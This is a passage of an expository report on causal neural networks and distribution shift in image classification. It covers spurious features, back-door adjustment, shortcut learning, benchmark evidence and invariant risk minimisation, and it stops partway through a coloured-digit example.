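# Causal neural networks and distribution shift in image classification

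## Background: classifiers, shifts and causal graphs

A causal neural network is a neural network designed to separate the information that makes an input what its label says it is from the information that merely tends to accompany the label. In a photograph labelled "cow", the shape of the animal is a causal feature and the meadow behind it is a spurious one, so the network should base its prediction on the animal's shape. The idea comes from causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies the effects of acting on a system rather than only observing it. In image classification, researchers hope that this approach will keep networks accurate when new images differ from the training images, such as when they show animals in unfamiliar places, belong to classes with few training examples, or have been altered by an attacker.

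### How an image classifier learns

An image classifier maps a grid of pixels to one label from a fixed list. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers. The main body of the network, called the backbone, turns these into a much shorter list called the feature vector. In ResNet-18, a small convolutional network common in this literature, the feature vector has 512 entries. A final layer computes a score for each class, called a logit, as a weighted sum of those entries plus a constant. The softmax function then converts the logits to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results. For example, logits of 3, 1 and 0 for cow, camel and dog become probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

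Training needs a measure of error, the loss. For classifiers it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the correct label. In the example the loss is 0.17 if the animal is a cow and 2.17 if it is a camel, so confident mistakes cost far more than mild ones. The training procedure adjusts the network's weights in small steps, batch by batch, to lower the average loss over all n training images:

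(1/n) Σᵢ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f is the network, xᵢ an image and yᵢ its label. Statisticians call this average the empirical risk, so ordinary training is also called empirical risk minimisation (ERM).

An engineer wants a classifier with low risk, which is the expected loss over the whole population of images. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*, from Dive into Deep Learning, explains that the average loss on the training set stands in for the risk because nobody can collect the whole population. This substitution assumes that every pair of image X and label Y, in training and afterwards, is drawn independently from the same distribution P(X,Y). Such data are called "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) point out in *Towards Causal Representation Learning* that statistical theory offers strong guarantees for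 i.i.d. data, with suitable algorithms converging to the lowest achievable risk as the amount of data grows.

They also point out that benchmark builders can make the assumption true through the way they build the test. The usual method is to hold back some of the collected images at random, train the network on the rest and count how many of the held-back images it labels correctly. A high score is good evidence of accuracy on images gathered in the same way, but very little evidence for any others. Dive into Deep Learning describes a company that trained a roadside detector for self-driving cars partly on scenes from a game engine. The detector worked very well on test scenes from the same engine but failed in a real car, because it had learned to recognize the one simple texture that the engine used for every roadside.

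### Three ways in which test images can differ

Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data a model meets later. To say what has shifted, it helps to take the joint distribution apart, which one can do in two ways:

P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

P(X) is the distribution of images, and P(Y|X) is the probability of each label for a given image. P(Y) is the frequency of each class, and P(X|Y) is the distribution of images within a class. Learning from old data is hopeless unless something stays fixed when the data shifts. In the textbook's extreme case, the photographs stay the same but every cat now counts as a dog, and the change can't be detected from any amount of old data.

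In a change of context, familiar objects appear against new backgrounds. Suppose that nearly all the cows in the training set stand on grass, and that the test set shows them on sand. P(X) has changed, since beach cows have gone from rare to common, and so has P(X|Y), what a typical cow photograph looks like. P(Y|X) has not changed, because anyone who sees the animal on the sand will still call it a cow. Textbooks call a new P(X) with an unchanged P(Y|X) covariate shift. The term obscures the source of the trouble, which is that the relation between the *background* S and the label, P(Y|S), has changed a great deal. A network that relies on grass has learned a relation that no longer holds. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) has a more informative category for such shifts, in which the underlying task is stable and a "nuisance mechanism" changes.

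Label shift is a change in class frequencies, P(Y), that leaves P(X|Y) unchanged. The relevant case here is long-tailed classification, where a few head classes have most of the training images, many tail classes have a handful each, and the test set has the same number of images from every class. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021) treats it as a special case of label shift. The effect on P(Y|X) depends on how clear the image is. An image that could only show a yak has the same label whatever the class frequencies. But if a blurred photograph is equally typical of cows and yaks, and the training set has 100 cows for every yak, the correct probability of "cow" is 100/101, or about 99%, on the training distribution and 50% on a balanced test set. A network that has learned the training frequencies will classify nearly all such images as cows.

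Adversarial examples are images deliberately altered, often invisibly to a person, so that a classifier gets them wrong. The attacker starts from an ordinary image x and looks for an altered image x̃ that raises the network's loss while staying within a small distance ε of x. A common limit is 8/255, which allows each colour value in a pixel to change by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255. The label stays the same, so P(Y) and, by human judgement, P(Y|X) are unchanged, while P(X) and P(X|Y) move towards images that a camera would be unlikely to produce. Unlike other shifts, this one depends on the network under attack, because the attacker exploits that network's weaknesses. Schölkopf and colleagues describe adversarial examples as tiny but targeted violations of the i.i.d. assumption.

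In concept shift, P(Y|X) changes because people use the label differently, as Americans from different regions do with the names of soft drinks. Separating an object from its background does not help in this case, because the object's own label has changed.

### Confounders, mediators and do(X)

Context shift depends on the difference between what goes along with a label and what makes it correct, and causal graphs can represent such differences. Each variable is a point, and an arrow runs from one variable to another if the first directly influences the second. *Causal Inference in medicine and in health policy, a summary* (Zhang, Ramezani and Naeim, 2021) uses a real comparison of two kidney stone treatments, open surgery and a procedure that needs only a small puncture. The figures are for patients whose treatment succeeded.

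| | Open surgery | Small puncture |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

The puncture looks better over all patients, but surgery does better both among patients with small stones and among patients with large ones. This reversal happened because doctors sent most patients with large stones to surgery, and large stones are harder to treat by either method. In the graph, stone size has an arrow to treatment and another to recovery. A common cause like this is called a confounder. It makes two variables correlate even if neither affects the other, and if one does affect the other, as treatment affects recovery here, it distorts the apparent effect.

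A mediator, unlike a confounder, lies on the path from cause to effect. If surgery works by leaving less of the stone behind, then the amount left is a mediator (treatment → remaining stone → recovery). Comparing patients whose stones were equally large before treatment removes a distortion, but comparing only patients with equal amounts of stone left afterward would remove part of the benefit we want to measure.

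The goal is to find the recovery rate if *everyone* had surgery. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this as P(Y|do(X)), where X is now the treatment and Y is recovery, to distinguish it from P(Y|X), the rate among those who happened to have surgery. The operation do(X) is an intervention, which sets X from outside and overrides whatever normally determines it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), an intervention breaks the arrows in the graph that point into X and leaves the others intact. A randomised trial does this physically by assigning the treatment with a coin flip. Where no trial is possible, researchers can sometimes compute the recovery rate under intervention from ordinary records, in three steps.

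1. Split the rate by stone size s: P(Y|do(X)) = Σₛ P(Y|do(X), s) P(s|do(X)).
2. Choosing a treatment does not alter the size the stone already had, so P(s|do(X)) is just P(s).
3. Among patients with stones of the same size, no other common cause links treatment and recovery (this is an assumption), so it makes no difference whether the treatment was imposed or merely observed: P(Y|do(X), s) = P(Y|X, s).

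The result is the back-door formula:

P(Y|do(X)) = Σₛ P(Y|X, s) P(s)

The observed rate has almost the same form:

P(Y|X) = Σₛ P(Y|X, s) P(s|X)

The observed rate and the back-door formula differ only in how they weight the two stone sizes. The observed rate for surgery uses the proportions among surgery patients, 25% small and 75% large, which gives 78%. The back-door formula uses the proportions among all patients, 51% small and 49% large, which gives 0.93 × 0.51 + 0.73 × 0.49, or 83%. The same correction lowers the rate for the puncture from 83% to 78%, so surgery is the better treatment even though its observed rate is lower.

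The formula takes its name from the path treatment ← stone size → recovery, which enters the treatment "by the back door", through an arrow that points into it. The variables in the sum must block every such path, and none of them may be an effect of X, which rules out mediators. Checking whether a set of variables meets these conditions requires the graph as well as the records. If the doctors had also based their choice of treatment on patients' general health without recording it, the formula would still have produced an estimate, but an incorrect one.

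### From patients to pictures

Designers of causal neural networks apply the formula to images by letting X be the image, Y its label and S the spurious information, such as background or lighting. Suppose that half the photographs in a collection show grass and half show sand, and that a network, shown the same animal, gives "cow" a probability of 0.98 on grass and 0.40 on sand. An ordinary classifier would give 0.40 for the photograph with sand. The back-door average is 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.40, or 0.69, whichever background the photograph has.

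The analogy is imperfect, although both cases use the same formula. A hospital records treatment and stone size separately, and has patients in every combination. A photograph includes its background, so the data do not contain "this image, but with sand", and the X in P(Y|X, s) has to stand for what remains of the image without its background. *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning* (2023), a survey, observes that adjustment-based methods have implicitly changed the meaning of "causal feature". Earlier work used the term for a hidden factor in the world that generated the image, while these methods use it for information that a network decodes from the image. This makes the sum practical to compute for something as large as an image, but the result can be no more accurate than the decoding.

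### What counts as a causal neural network

This report uses the definition of a causal network from *Measuring the Effect of Causal Disentanglement on the Adversarial Robustness* (2023). In that paper, Ness, Marijan and Bose call a network causal if it "aims to explicitly separate the causally linked and spuriously correlated information" in an input with respect to a label. They write C for the causal part, which is the information that defines the subject named by the label, and S for everything else, including background, lighting, camera angle and lens distortion. A network qualifies by its design, whether or not the separation succeeds. The three researchers tested four such networks and found that how well they separated C from S varied widely.

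According to Ness and colleagues, most of these networks are meant to compute the back-door formula but can only approximate it. Nobody can sum over every possible background, and the network has to isolate S before it can average over it. They identify three design choices that success depends on.

The separation mechanism splits the network's internal representation into a C stream and an S stream. It can be as simple as a layer with two outputs, but most designers add a constraint to make the streams complementary. Some networks project the feature vector onto two sets of directions at right angles to each other. Others compute an attention map that weights each part of the features between 0 and 1, then send the weighted features to one stream and the remainder to the other. A network can also mask out the pixels that matter most for the classification and treat the rest as S.

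An intervention mechanism approximates the sum over s. Computing the sum exactly would require photographing every class under all possible lighting conditions and from every angle. Networks instead add random noise to the S stream to imitate other backgrounds, sort the training images into groups with similar S and average over the groups, or store S samples from earlier images and combine each new image with them.

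The auxiliary loss is an extra training objective. It is needed because a separation mechanism can keep two streams apart without determining which carries the cow and which the meadow. The C stream learns its content from the main task, because the network classifies from it. The S stream needs its own task. In some designs it is used to pick or create harder training images, and in others it also has to predict the label. Ness and colleagues cite a proof by Francesco Locatello and co-workers that a network cannot learn to separate the underlying factors of its data without any supervision, so the separation has to come from the architecture, the losses, or the way the designer divides up the data.

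Ness and colleagues adopted the name "causal neural network" for their own paper, and it is not a standard term. Much related work goes under "causal representation learning", which Schölkopf and colleagues define more broadly as the discovery of high-level causal variables from low-level observations such as pixels. That term is still in use, for example in the title of *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026). "Causal feature learning" is older, going back at least to *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (2014). There is no agreed hierarchy among these terms. *A Review of Causal Feature Learning in Deep Learning Image Classification Models* treats causal representation learning as one of four branches of causal feature learning, alongside finding causal features, estimating their effects and removing spurious correlations. It would count as causal feature learning any method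 that builds causal relationships from pixels up to whole-image concepts.

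## Why ordinary classifiers lose accuracy under distribution shift

Ordinary training uses any information that lowers the average error on the training set. If most of the cows in that set stand in meadows, the meadow helps the classifier identify them. A small example with invented numbers shows how relying on the background can be the best possible strategy on the training distribution but fail badly on others.

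### Cows, camels and what they stand on

A collection of 10,000 photographs has equal numbers of cows and camels. Of the cows, 95% stand on grass and 5% on sand, and the percentages are reversed for the camels. The animals are far from the camera, so shape is an imperfect clue, and only 80% of them have the outline of their own species while 20% look more like the other. Within each class, shape and background are independent, so a cow on sand is as likely to have a cow's outline as a cow on grass.

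Take a photograph of a cow-shaped animal on sand. Bayes' rule multiplies the frequency of each class by the probability that the class would produce these two clues, then divides the figure for cows by the total:

P(cow | cow shape, sand) = (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.95) = 0.020 / 0.115 ≈ 0.17

The animal's shape favours "cow" by 4 to 1, but the sand favours "camel" by 19 to 1, so the animal is nearly five times as likely to be a camel as a cow. The same calculation applies to the other combinations.

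| Photograph | Cows | Camels | P(cow) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow shape on grass | 3,800 | 50 | 0.99 |
| Camel shape on grass | 950 | 200 | 0.83 |
| Cow shape on sand | 200 | 950 | 0.17 |
| Camel shape on sand | 50 | 3,800 | 0.01 |

For new photographs from the same source, the most accurate rule based on shape and background picks the more likely class in each row. It answers "cow" for every photograph with grass and "camel" for every photograph with sand. Shape affects only the confidence of the answer. The rule is right 95% of the time.

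Suppose someone uses the classifier where only 10% of each species stands on its usual background. The rule is then right 10% of the time, far worse than a coin toss. Real shifts are usually milder. Chaibub Neto (2020), in *Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment for feature representations learned by deep models*, imagines one collection of images with cows from French farms and camels from Middle Eastern deserts, and another with cows from semi-arid parts of Africa, where the pasture turns beige in the dry season.

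Back-door adjustment averages over the two backgrounds instead, with a weight of 0.5 for each because they are equally common in the collection:

P(cow | do(cow shape)) = 0.5 × 0.987 + 0.5 × 0.174 ≈ 0.58

P(cow | do(camel shape)) = 0.5 × 0.826 + 0.5 × 0.013 ≈ 0.42

The decision now depends on shape. It is right 80% of the time in both the original collection and the new place, because shape is equally informative in both. However, 0.58 is too low as a measure of confidence, since a cow-shaped animal is a cow 80% of the time in either place. The formula averages probabilities that already reflect the training backgrounds, so it ranks the two shapes correctly but understates how much shape reveals.

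If nothing shifts, the adjustment lowers accuracy by 15 percentage points, from 95% to 80%. Whether it is worthwhile depends on where the classifier will be used. The accuracy of the background rule equals the share of animals that keep their usual background, so the rule beats shape as long as that share stays above 80%. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) presents a theorem that ordinary training on a single environment will exploit spurious features and that a predictor restricted to causal features will do equally well everywhere. The proof is loose, and the theorem's criterion is how well a classifier does in its worst environment. An engineer who expects only mild shifts may reasonably prefer the background rule.

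The adjustment also needs some cows on sand. If every cow in the collection stood on grass and every camel on sand, P(cow) would be 1 for all photographs with grass and 0 for all those with sand, and the average would be 0.5 for both shapes. The adjustment distinguishes the shapes in the collection above only because 500 of the 10,000 animals stand on the "wrong" background.

### The same trade-off with coloured digits

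Chaibub Neto tested this trade-off on real networks that had to tell handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. In the training set, 98% of the low digits were green and 98% of the high digits were red, so colour stood in for the background. One test set kept the 98% match between colour and label, and five others reduced it to 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10%. Chaibub Neto ran the experiment 100 times, recolouring the images each time.

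The adjustment starts with a network trained in the ordinary way. The last layer before the output has 16 features. For each feature, a linear regression on the training set estimates how much of its value is associated with the label and how much with the colour. Chaibub Neto subtracts the colour part from the features of both training and test images, then fits a new final classifier to the adjusted features.

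The unadjusted networks lost more accuracy with each step away from the training colours, while the adjusted ones stayed accurate. When the colours had not shifted, or still matched 90% of the time, the unadjusted networks did better because colour was still a useful clue, which the adjustment had discarded. The cow example showed the same kind of loss, at 15 points. The loss is smaller here because a digit's shape identifies it correctly much more than 80% of the time.

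Chaibub Neto also tried the simpler method of balancing the training set, so that each of the four combinations of colour and label made up a quarter of the images. This helped, but under strong shifts the balanced networks lost considerably more accuracy than the adjusted ones. Balancing prevents the final classifier from learning a link between colour and label, but colour still affects the features of every test image. Subtraction removes that effect from the test features too, but it requires someone to record the colour of each test image. For photographs of animals, that would mean recording every background.

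### Why networks use the background when the shape would do

In the cow example, shape was a weak clue, so an accurate classifier had to use the background. In most real photographs, the shape is clearer. When shape alone is enough to identify the animal, a classifier could ignore the background without losing accuracy, but networks often still use it.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test images from the training distribution but fails on images from other distributions. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training set, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than random guessing when the objects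 appeared in other positions, because it had learned the positions. It could also have classified the training pictures by shape or, since the moons were smaller, by counting white pixels. The training pictures did not show that the researchers intended it to use shape.

A network's design partly determines which of these rules it learns. According to Geirhos and colleagues, a convolutional network could not have used the position shortcut. The usual classification loss also matters, because once one clue predicts the labels well, the loss is low and drives little further learning. Geirhos and colleagues' examples from photographs include a network that labelled an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep, and standard networks that mistake a cat for an elephant if its fur has the texture of elephant skin.

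Networks also seem to favour the simplest clue available, a tendency that researchers call simplicity bias. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a clue's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes using that clue alone. In one experiment, they placed a handwritten 0 above pictures of cars and a handwritten 1 above pictures of trucks. One of the four networks they tested reached 95.4% accuracy from the vehicles alone. But when trained on the combined pictures, all four networks used only the digit. Replacing the vehicles with random ones did not change the networks' output, while replacing the digits reduced their accuracy to chance.

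In another experiment, with artificial data, a simple clue predicted the label 95% of the time and several complex clues predicted it every time. Networks that could reach 100% accuracy with the complex clues alone reached only about 95% when the simple clue was present, because they used it and ignored the rest. Relying on the simple clue therefore reduced accuracy even on the training distribution, whereas in the cow example, following the background was the best strategy for that distribution.

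Shah and colleagues built these datasets so that they could specify the features exactly. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) observe that earlier demonstrations relied on such semi-synthetic data because the field had no general, rigorous definition of a feature. They supplied one and established simplicity bias under it, but only for networks with a single hidden layer. Shah and colleagues only hypothesize that the spurious features in natural photographs are the simple ones, such as a patch of green, which is simpler than the outline of a cow.

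Simplicity cannot be the whole explanation. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied tasks in which the causal feature always predicts the label and a linear boundary is enough to separate the classes with it, while the background predicts the label only most of the time. Ordinarily trained classifiers still used the background. The researchers traced this to two properties of the training data.

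One reason classifiers rely on the background is geometric. Given enough time, gradient descent on a linear classifier approaches the solution that separates the classes by a fixed margin with the smallest possible weights. On two standard image collections, Nagarajan and colleagues found that the weights have to grow as the number of images grows, which they suspect is because a larger collection contains more odd-looking examples. Recognising every cow and camel by shape therefore requires large weights. The classifier can use smaller weights if it relies on the background for most animals and uses shape for the few in unusual places. Suppose that those exceptions, taken alone, need weights only a sixteenth as large as the full collection does. Nagarajan and colleagues' formula then gives the background a weight of at least 1 − 2√(1/16), or 0.5. Moving an animal to the other background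 changes its score by twice that weight, which is enough to erase the margin for the photographs closest to the boundary.

The other property is statistical, and it matters because training stops after a limited time. At the start, all images have about the same loss, so the first step gives each clue a weight proportional to how often it agrees with the label minus how often it disagrees. A perfect shape clue gets 1, and a background that is right 95% of the time gets 0.95 − 0.05, or 0.90. Later steps should reduce the background's share, but they get smaller as the loss falls. The background's influence relative to shape shrinks roughly as 1/ln(t), where t is the training time, so halving that influence requires squaring the training time, for example from 1,000 steps to a million.

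To isolate this effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues built a set of images in which a spurious feature matched the label exactly half the time. They then duplicated the matching images until these outnumbered the others by ten to one. The duplicates left the geometry of the data unchanged, yet networks trained on the larger set depended more on the spurious feature. The researchers conclude that no single mechanism explains these failures, even in very simple tasks, and they question whether a single remedy could fix them all.

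### How much accuracy networks have lost

In one of the best-documented cases, several research groups reported in 2020 that networks could detect COVID-19 in chest radiographs with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way and tested them on images from other hospitals. Their first dataset combined 408 positive radiographs from scientific publications and websites with 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital. The second had 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative radiographs from one region of Spain.

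DeGrave and colleagues measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen positive image a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Networks trained on either dataset scored above 0.99 on images held back from that dataset, but only 0.76 and 0.70 on images from the other, losing about half of their advantage over guessing.

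The researchers checked several other possible causes of this drop. Simpler networks had the same gap. So did networks tested with stricter labels, under which a radiograph counted as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease in it. This made it unlikely that the gap was due to different definitions of "positive" in the two datasets.

Editing the images gave more direct evidence. Radiographs carry small markers that distinguish the patient's left from right, and the style of these markers differed between the positive and negative sources. In one negative radiograph, pasting in the marker from a positive image raised the network's predicted odds of COVID-19 from about one in a million to about even. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Even the external scores may overstate how well the networks detect the disease, since some shortcuts, such as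 the patient's position or sex, could also work at the new hospitals.

Every positive image in the first dataset came from one source and every negative image from another, so any consistent difference between the sources separated the classes perfectly. The Spanish data had a milder version of the same flaw, because its positives and negatives came from separate archives in the same region. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every hospital in a study contribute both positive and negative cases. Janizek adds that changing the network's architecture had little effect, while collecting better data helped a lot.

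Later work supports the emphasis on data collection. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that can detect only one kind of difference, such as sharpness. If such a network can tell positive from negative radiographs, the dataset contains a shortcut of that kind. The paper reports shortcuts in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a public collection that computer scientists assembled, but neither shortcut in three collections curated by medical professionals.

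Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, assembled ten datasets with shifts that arise in practice, such as new hospitals, new cameras and later years. Models trained in the ordinary way performed substantially worse on the shifted data in all ten, and existing methods for coping with shifts did not close the gap. In one dataset, a network classifies land use in satellite images. It was right for 55.3% of test images from the Americas and 32.8% of those from Africa, although the training set included both regions.

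These results show that large drops occur in realistic settings, but not how often. Koh and colleagues chose datasets because the shifts in them hurt performance, and left out others in which the shift made no appreciable difference, such as one on object recognition for self-driving cars in different locations.

The figures are also old, dating from 2020, and describe networks trained for a single task, some of them after earlier training on ImageNet, a large database of everyday photographs. ImageNet training did not prevent the radiograph networks from losing accuracy. The pretrained vision models of 2026 have learned from much larger and more varied collections, and these results don't show how large their accuracy gaps are. More varied data should contain more cows on sand, which the classifier in the worked example needs. But Geirhos and colleagues argued in 2020 that enlarging a dataset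 by orders of magnitude does not remove its shortcuts, because large collections have systematic biases too. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* similarly notes that adding data does not necessarily help, and names shortcut learning as a major reason why the first year of COVID-19 research produced so few clinically usable imaging models.

### Losses that have other causes

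A drop in accuracy under distribution shift does not by itself show that a network relied on spurious features. One of the WILDS datasets consists of photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) describes a training set of 129,809 images from 243 cameras and a test set for new locations with 42,791 images from 48 others. A new camera changes the background, but also the angle, the lighting and the mix of animals. Many species are so rare that the test set has ten or fewer images of each. Some labels are also wrong, because annotators labelled whole video sequences and the animal may be missing from a particular frame. A network that ignored the background would still face these other difficulties.

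*Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that networks can also do worse on one group of images than on another because that group's images are more complex for the network, even when the groups are the same size and the data contain no obvious shortcut. This may partly explain the gap between Africa and the Americas in the satellite data, but the two accuracy figures alone are not enough to tell.

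The variants of ImageNet differ in how well they separate these causes. Geirhos and colleagues describe three:

- ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of corruption, including noise and blur, to the standard test images. The objects and backgrounds stay the same, so a drop here cannot come from unfamiliar surroundings.
- ObjectNet controls background, rotation and viewpoint, which allows researchers to measure the effect of each.
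- ImageNet-A collects natural photographs that several leading networks consistently got wrong. Its scores show how networks do on the hardest cases, and a low one could have almost any cause.

The division is not exact, because noise can also destroy a shortcut. If a network recognises cats by the texture of their fur, a little noise may hide the texture but leave the outline intact, so a network that used the outline would lose less accuracy.

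Nagarajan and colleagues drew a line on small photographs and matched its colour to the class during training only. A ResNet lost at least 10 percentage points of accuracy when the match disappeared. In another test, the line was unrelated to the class but was brighter in the test images than in the training images, as a camera fault might cause, and the ResNet lost at least 27 points. A method that removes features based on their correlation with the label would not have removed that line.

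The remedy for such losses may be quite different. Koh and colleagues cite work in which adding artificial blur to training images improved accuracy on real blurry photographs, without trying to separate the object from its background. They also cite evidence that such gains may not carry over. Networks that withstand corrupted images can still fail on images from a different dataset, and one method that improved robustness on a standard set of photographs consistently reduced it on satellite images.

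## What makes a feature causal, and what training data can reveal

In the examples so far, people decided that an animal's outline was a causal feature and the meadow behind it was not. A network has only images and labels, in which both the outline and the meadow predict "cow". To rely on the outline rather than the meadow, it needs a criterion that it can compute from data. Most proposals require the relation between a causal feature C and the label Y to stay the same when conditions change. That relation can be either P(Y|C) or P(C|Y), depending on whether the image causes the label or the label causes the image.

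### Three graphs for one photograph

In many collections, annotators labeled existing photographs, so the content of the image causes the label (C → Y). As long as the annotators follow the same rules, P(Y|C) stays constant, however the mix of photographs changes.

In a chest radiograph, the causal arrow seems to point the other way. The disease produced the shadow on the lung, so the label causes the image content (Y → C) and P(C|Y) should stay constant. Suppose that at every hospital, a certain shadow appears in 80% of patients with the disease and 10% of those without it. At a clinic where half the patients are ill, a patient with the shadow has an 89% chance of having the disease. At a clinic where only 5% are ill, the chance is 30%. Because P(Y|C) differs so much between the clinics, a method that keeps only features with a constant P(Y|C) might discard the shadow, even though it is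 a sign of the disease in both places.

In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012), Bernhard Schölkopf, Dominik Janzing and co-workers called learning causal if the network predicts an effect from its cause, and anticausal if it predicts a cause from its effect. They argued that extra unlabelled images can help only in the anticausal case, because when the image causes the label, the frequency of each image carries no information about how people label it.

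Other methods assume that a hidden variable, such as the animal in front of the camera, causes both the image and the label. In that case, neither P(Y|C) nor P(C|Y) is constant in general. P(Y|C) stays the same if the image is clear enough to reveal the hidden content, and P(C|Y) stays the same if each label stands for a single kind of content. The label "dog" covers many breeds, so if the training photographs show mostly poodles and the test photographs mostly huskies, P(C|Y) changes. P(Y|C) stays the same as long as the photographs are clear, because both breeds are still recognizable as dogs.

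| Assumed graph | Example | What stays constant | What may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| C → Y | Annotators label photographs | P(Y\|C) | How common each kind of image is |
| Y → C | Disease produces a shadow | P(C\|Y) | How common each class is |
| Hidden content → C and Y | An animal is photographed and named | P(Y\|C) for clear images, P(C\|Y) for uniform classes | How common each kind of content is |

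The anticausal graph also complicates the term "causal feature". The shadow counts as a causal feature here because it defines the subject of the label, but it is an effect of the disease. Yibo Jiang and Victor Veitch pointed out in *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts* (2022) that when the label causes the image, none of the label's causes are in the image, so a network restricted to predicting from causes has nothing to use.

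### The case for predicting from causes

Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen developed that advice in 2016 for tables of measured variables, under the name invariant causal prediction. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the reasoning with a small example. A quantity X₁ causes Y, which equals X₁ plus random noise with variance σ². Y in turn causes X₂, which equals Y plus noise with variance 1. The data come from two environments, one with σ² = 10 and one with σ² = 20. The best linear predictions of Y are as follows.

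| Predict Y from | σ² = 10 | σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ alone | 1.00 X₁ | 1.00 X₁ |
| X₂ alone | 0.95 X₂ | 0.98 X₂ |
| Both | 0.09 X₁ + 0.91 X₂ | 0.05 X₁ + 0.95 X₂ |

Only the rule based on the cause X₁ alone is the same in both environments. If someone sets X₂ to a million by hand, Y does not change, because X₂ is an effect of Y. But the two-variable rule from the first environment then predicts a value of about 909,000 for Y. The rule based on X₁ works as well as before.

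In general, some mechanism produces Y from its direct causes. An intervention on any other variable replaces that variable's mechanism but not Y's, so the relation between Y and its direct causes does not change. Arjovsky and colleagues state that a predictor does best in the worst possible environment if and only if it uses the direct causes of Y and nothing else.

This conclusion assumes that the graph has no loops, that the predictor has access to the causes, and that nobody interferes with the mechanism that produces Y, apart from changing its noise level within a finite range. The "worst possible environment" also includes extreme interventions, and protecting against them increases the error when X₂ is left alone. With σ² = 10, the mean squared error is 10 for the rule based on X₁ and 0.91 for the rule based on both variables. Someone who knows that nobody will tamper with X₂ should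 use both variables, just as the background was worth using for the cows and camels under mild shifts.

Peters and co-workers' method searches for a set of variables whose prediction errors have the same distribution in every environment. The number of possible sets doubles with each added variable, so the search is infeasible for the 150,000 numbers in a small photograph. Searching over pixels also wouldn't make sense because, as Arjovsky and colleagues observe, causation presumably runs between the things in the photograph, not between its pixels. A network therefore has to find variables that represent those things before it can choose among them.

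Causal knowledge is therefore enough for robustness under these conditions. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved a converse in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024): an agent that makes nearly optimal decisions under a large enough range of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. In their proof, they recover this model from the agent's behaviour by gradually varying an intervention and finding the point where the agent switches from one decision to another. That point determines one of the probabilities in the model.

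The theorem hardly applies to a fixed image classifier. Richens and Everitt's agent receives a description of each shift and may choose a new decision rule, whereas a trained classifier applies the same function everywhere. They also assume that no single rule is optimal under all the shifts, but designers of causal networks hope to find such a rule. For example, a network that recognises clear outlines would identify cows well on both grass and sand without any model of why cows stand in meadows. The result applies more naturally to systems that adapt after learning which environment they are in.

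### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues wanted to extend the idea of invariance to networks that learn their own features. Their method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), needs training data divided into environments, such as photographs from different countries. Most datasets once had such divisions. The handwritten digits in MNIST, for example, came from different writers under different conditions. Its builders shuffled the digits to make the training and test sets alike, which destroyed the record of which correlations held for every writer.

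IRM treats the network as a representation Φ, which produces the features, followed by a classifier w. Writing Rₑ for the average loss in environment e, the goal is:

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,
such that w minimises Rₑ(w̄∘Φ) over all classifiers w̄, for every e

IRM's objective combines ordinary training on all the environments with a requirement that a single classifier, given the features Φ(X), be the best possible for each environment separately. If Φ keeps the background, and grass means "cow" more often in one country than in another, the best classifier differs between the countries and the requirement fails. For the usual losses, the requirement is that the average label for each value of the features be the same in every environment, which for two classes means that P(Y|Φ(X)) is the same. IRM therefore relies on the relation that the annotator graph keeps fixed.

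Solving this exactly would mean training a new classifier for every environment each time Φ changes. The practical version, called IRMv1, replaces the inner level with a penalty:

minimise Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ ‖∇_w Rₑ(w·Φ)‖² ] over Φ, with the gradient taken at w = 1

Here Φ produces the final scores, and w is a single number, fixed at 1, that multiplies them. The gradient measures how quickly the loss in an environment changes as all the scores are scaled up or down. If the gradient is zero, scaling the scores would not improve the loss in that environment, and the penalty is zero. The weight λ balances invariance against accuracy on the training data.

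### The coloured digits

Arjovsky and colleagues tested the method on a version of MNIST in which colour predicts the label better than shape does. They built each example in three steps.

1. Give the digits 0 to 4 one preliminary label and 5 to 9 the other.
2. Swap the label with a probability of 25%. A perfect reader of digits is now right only 75% of the time.
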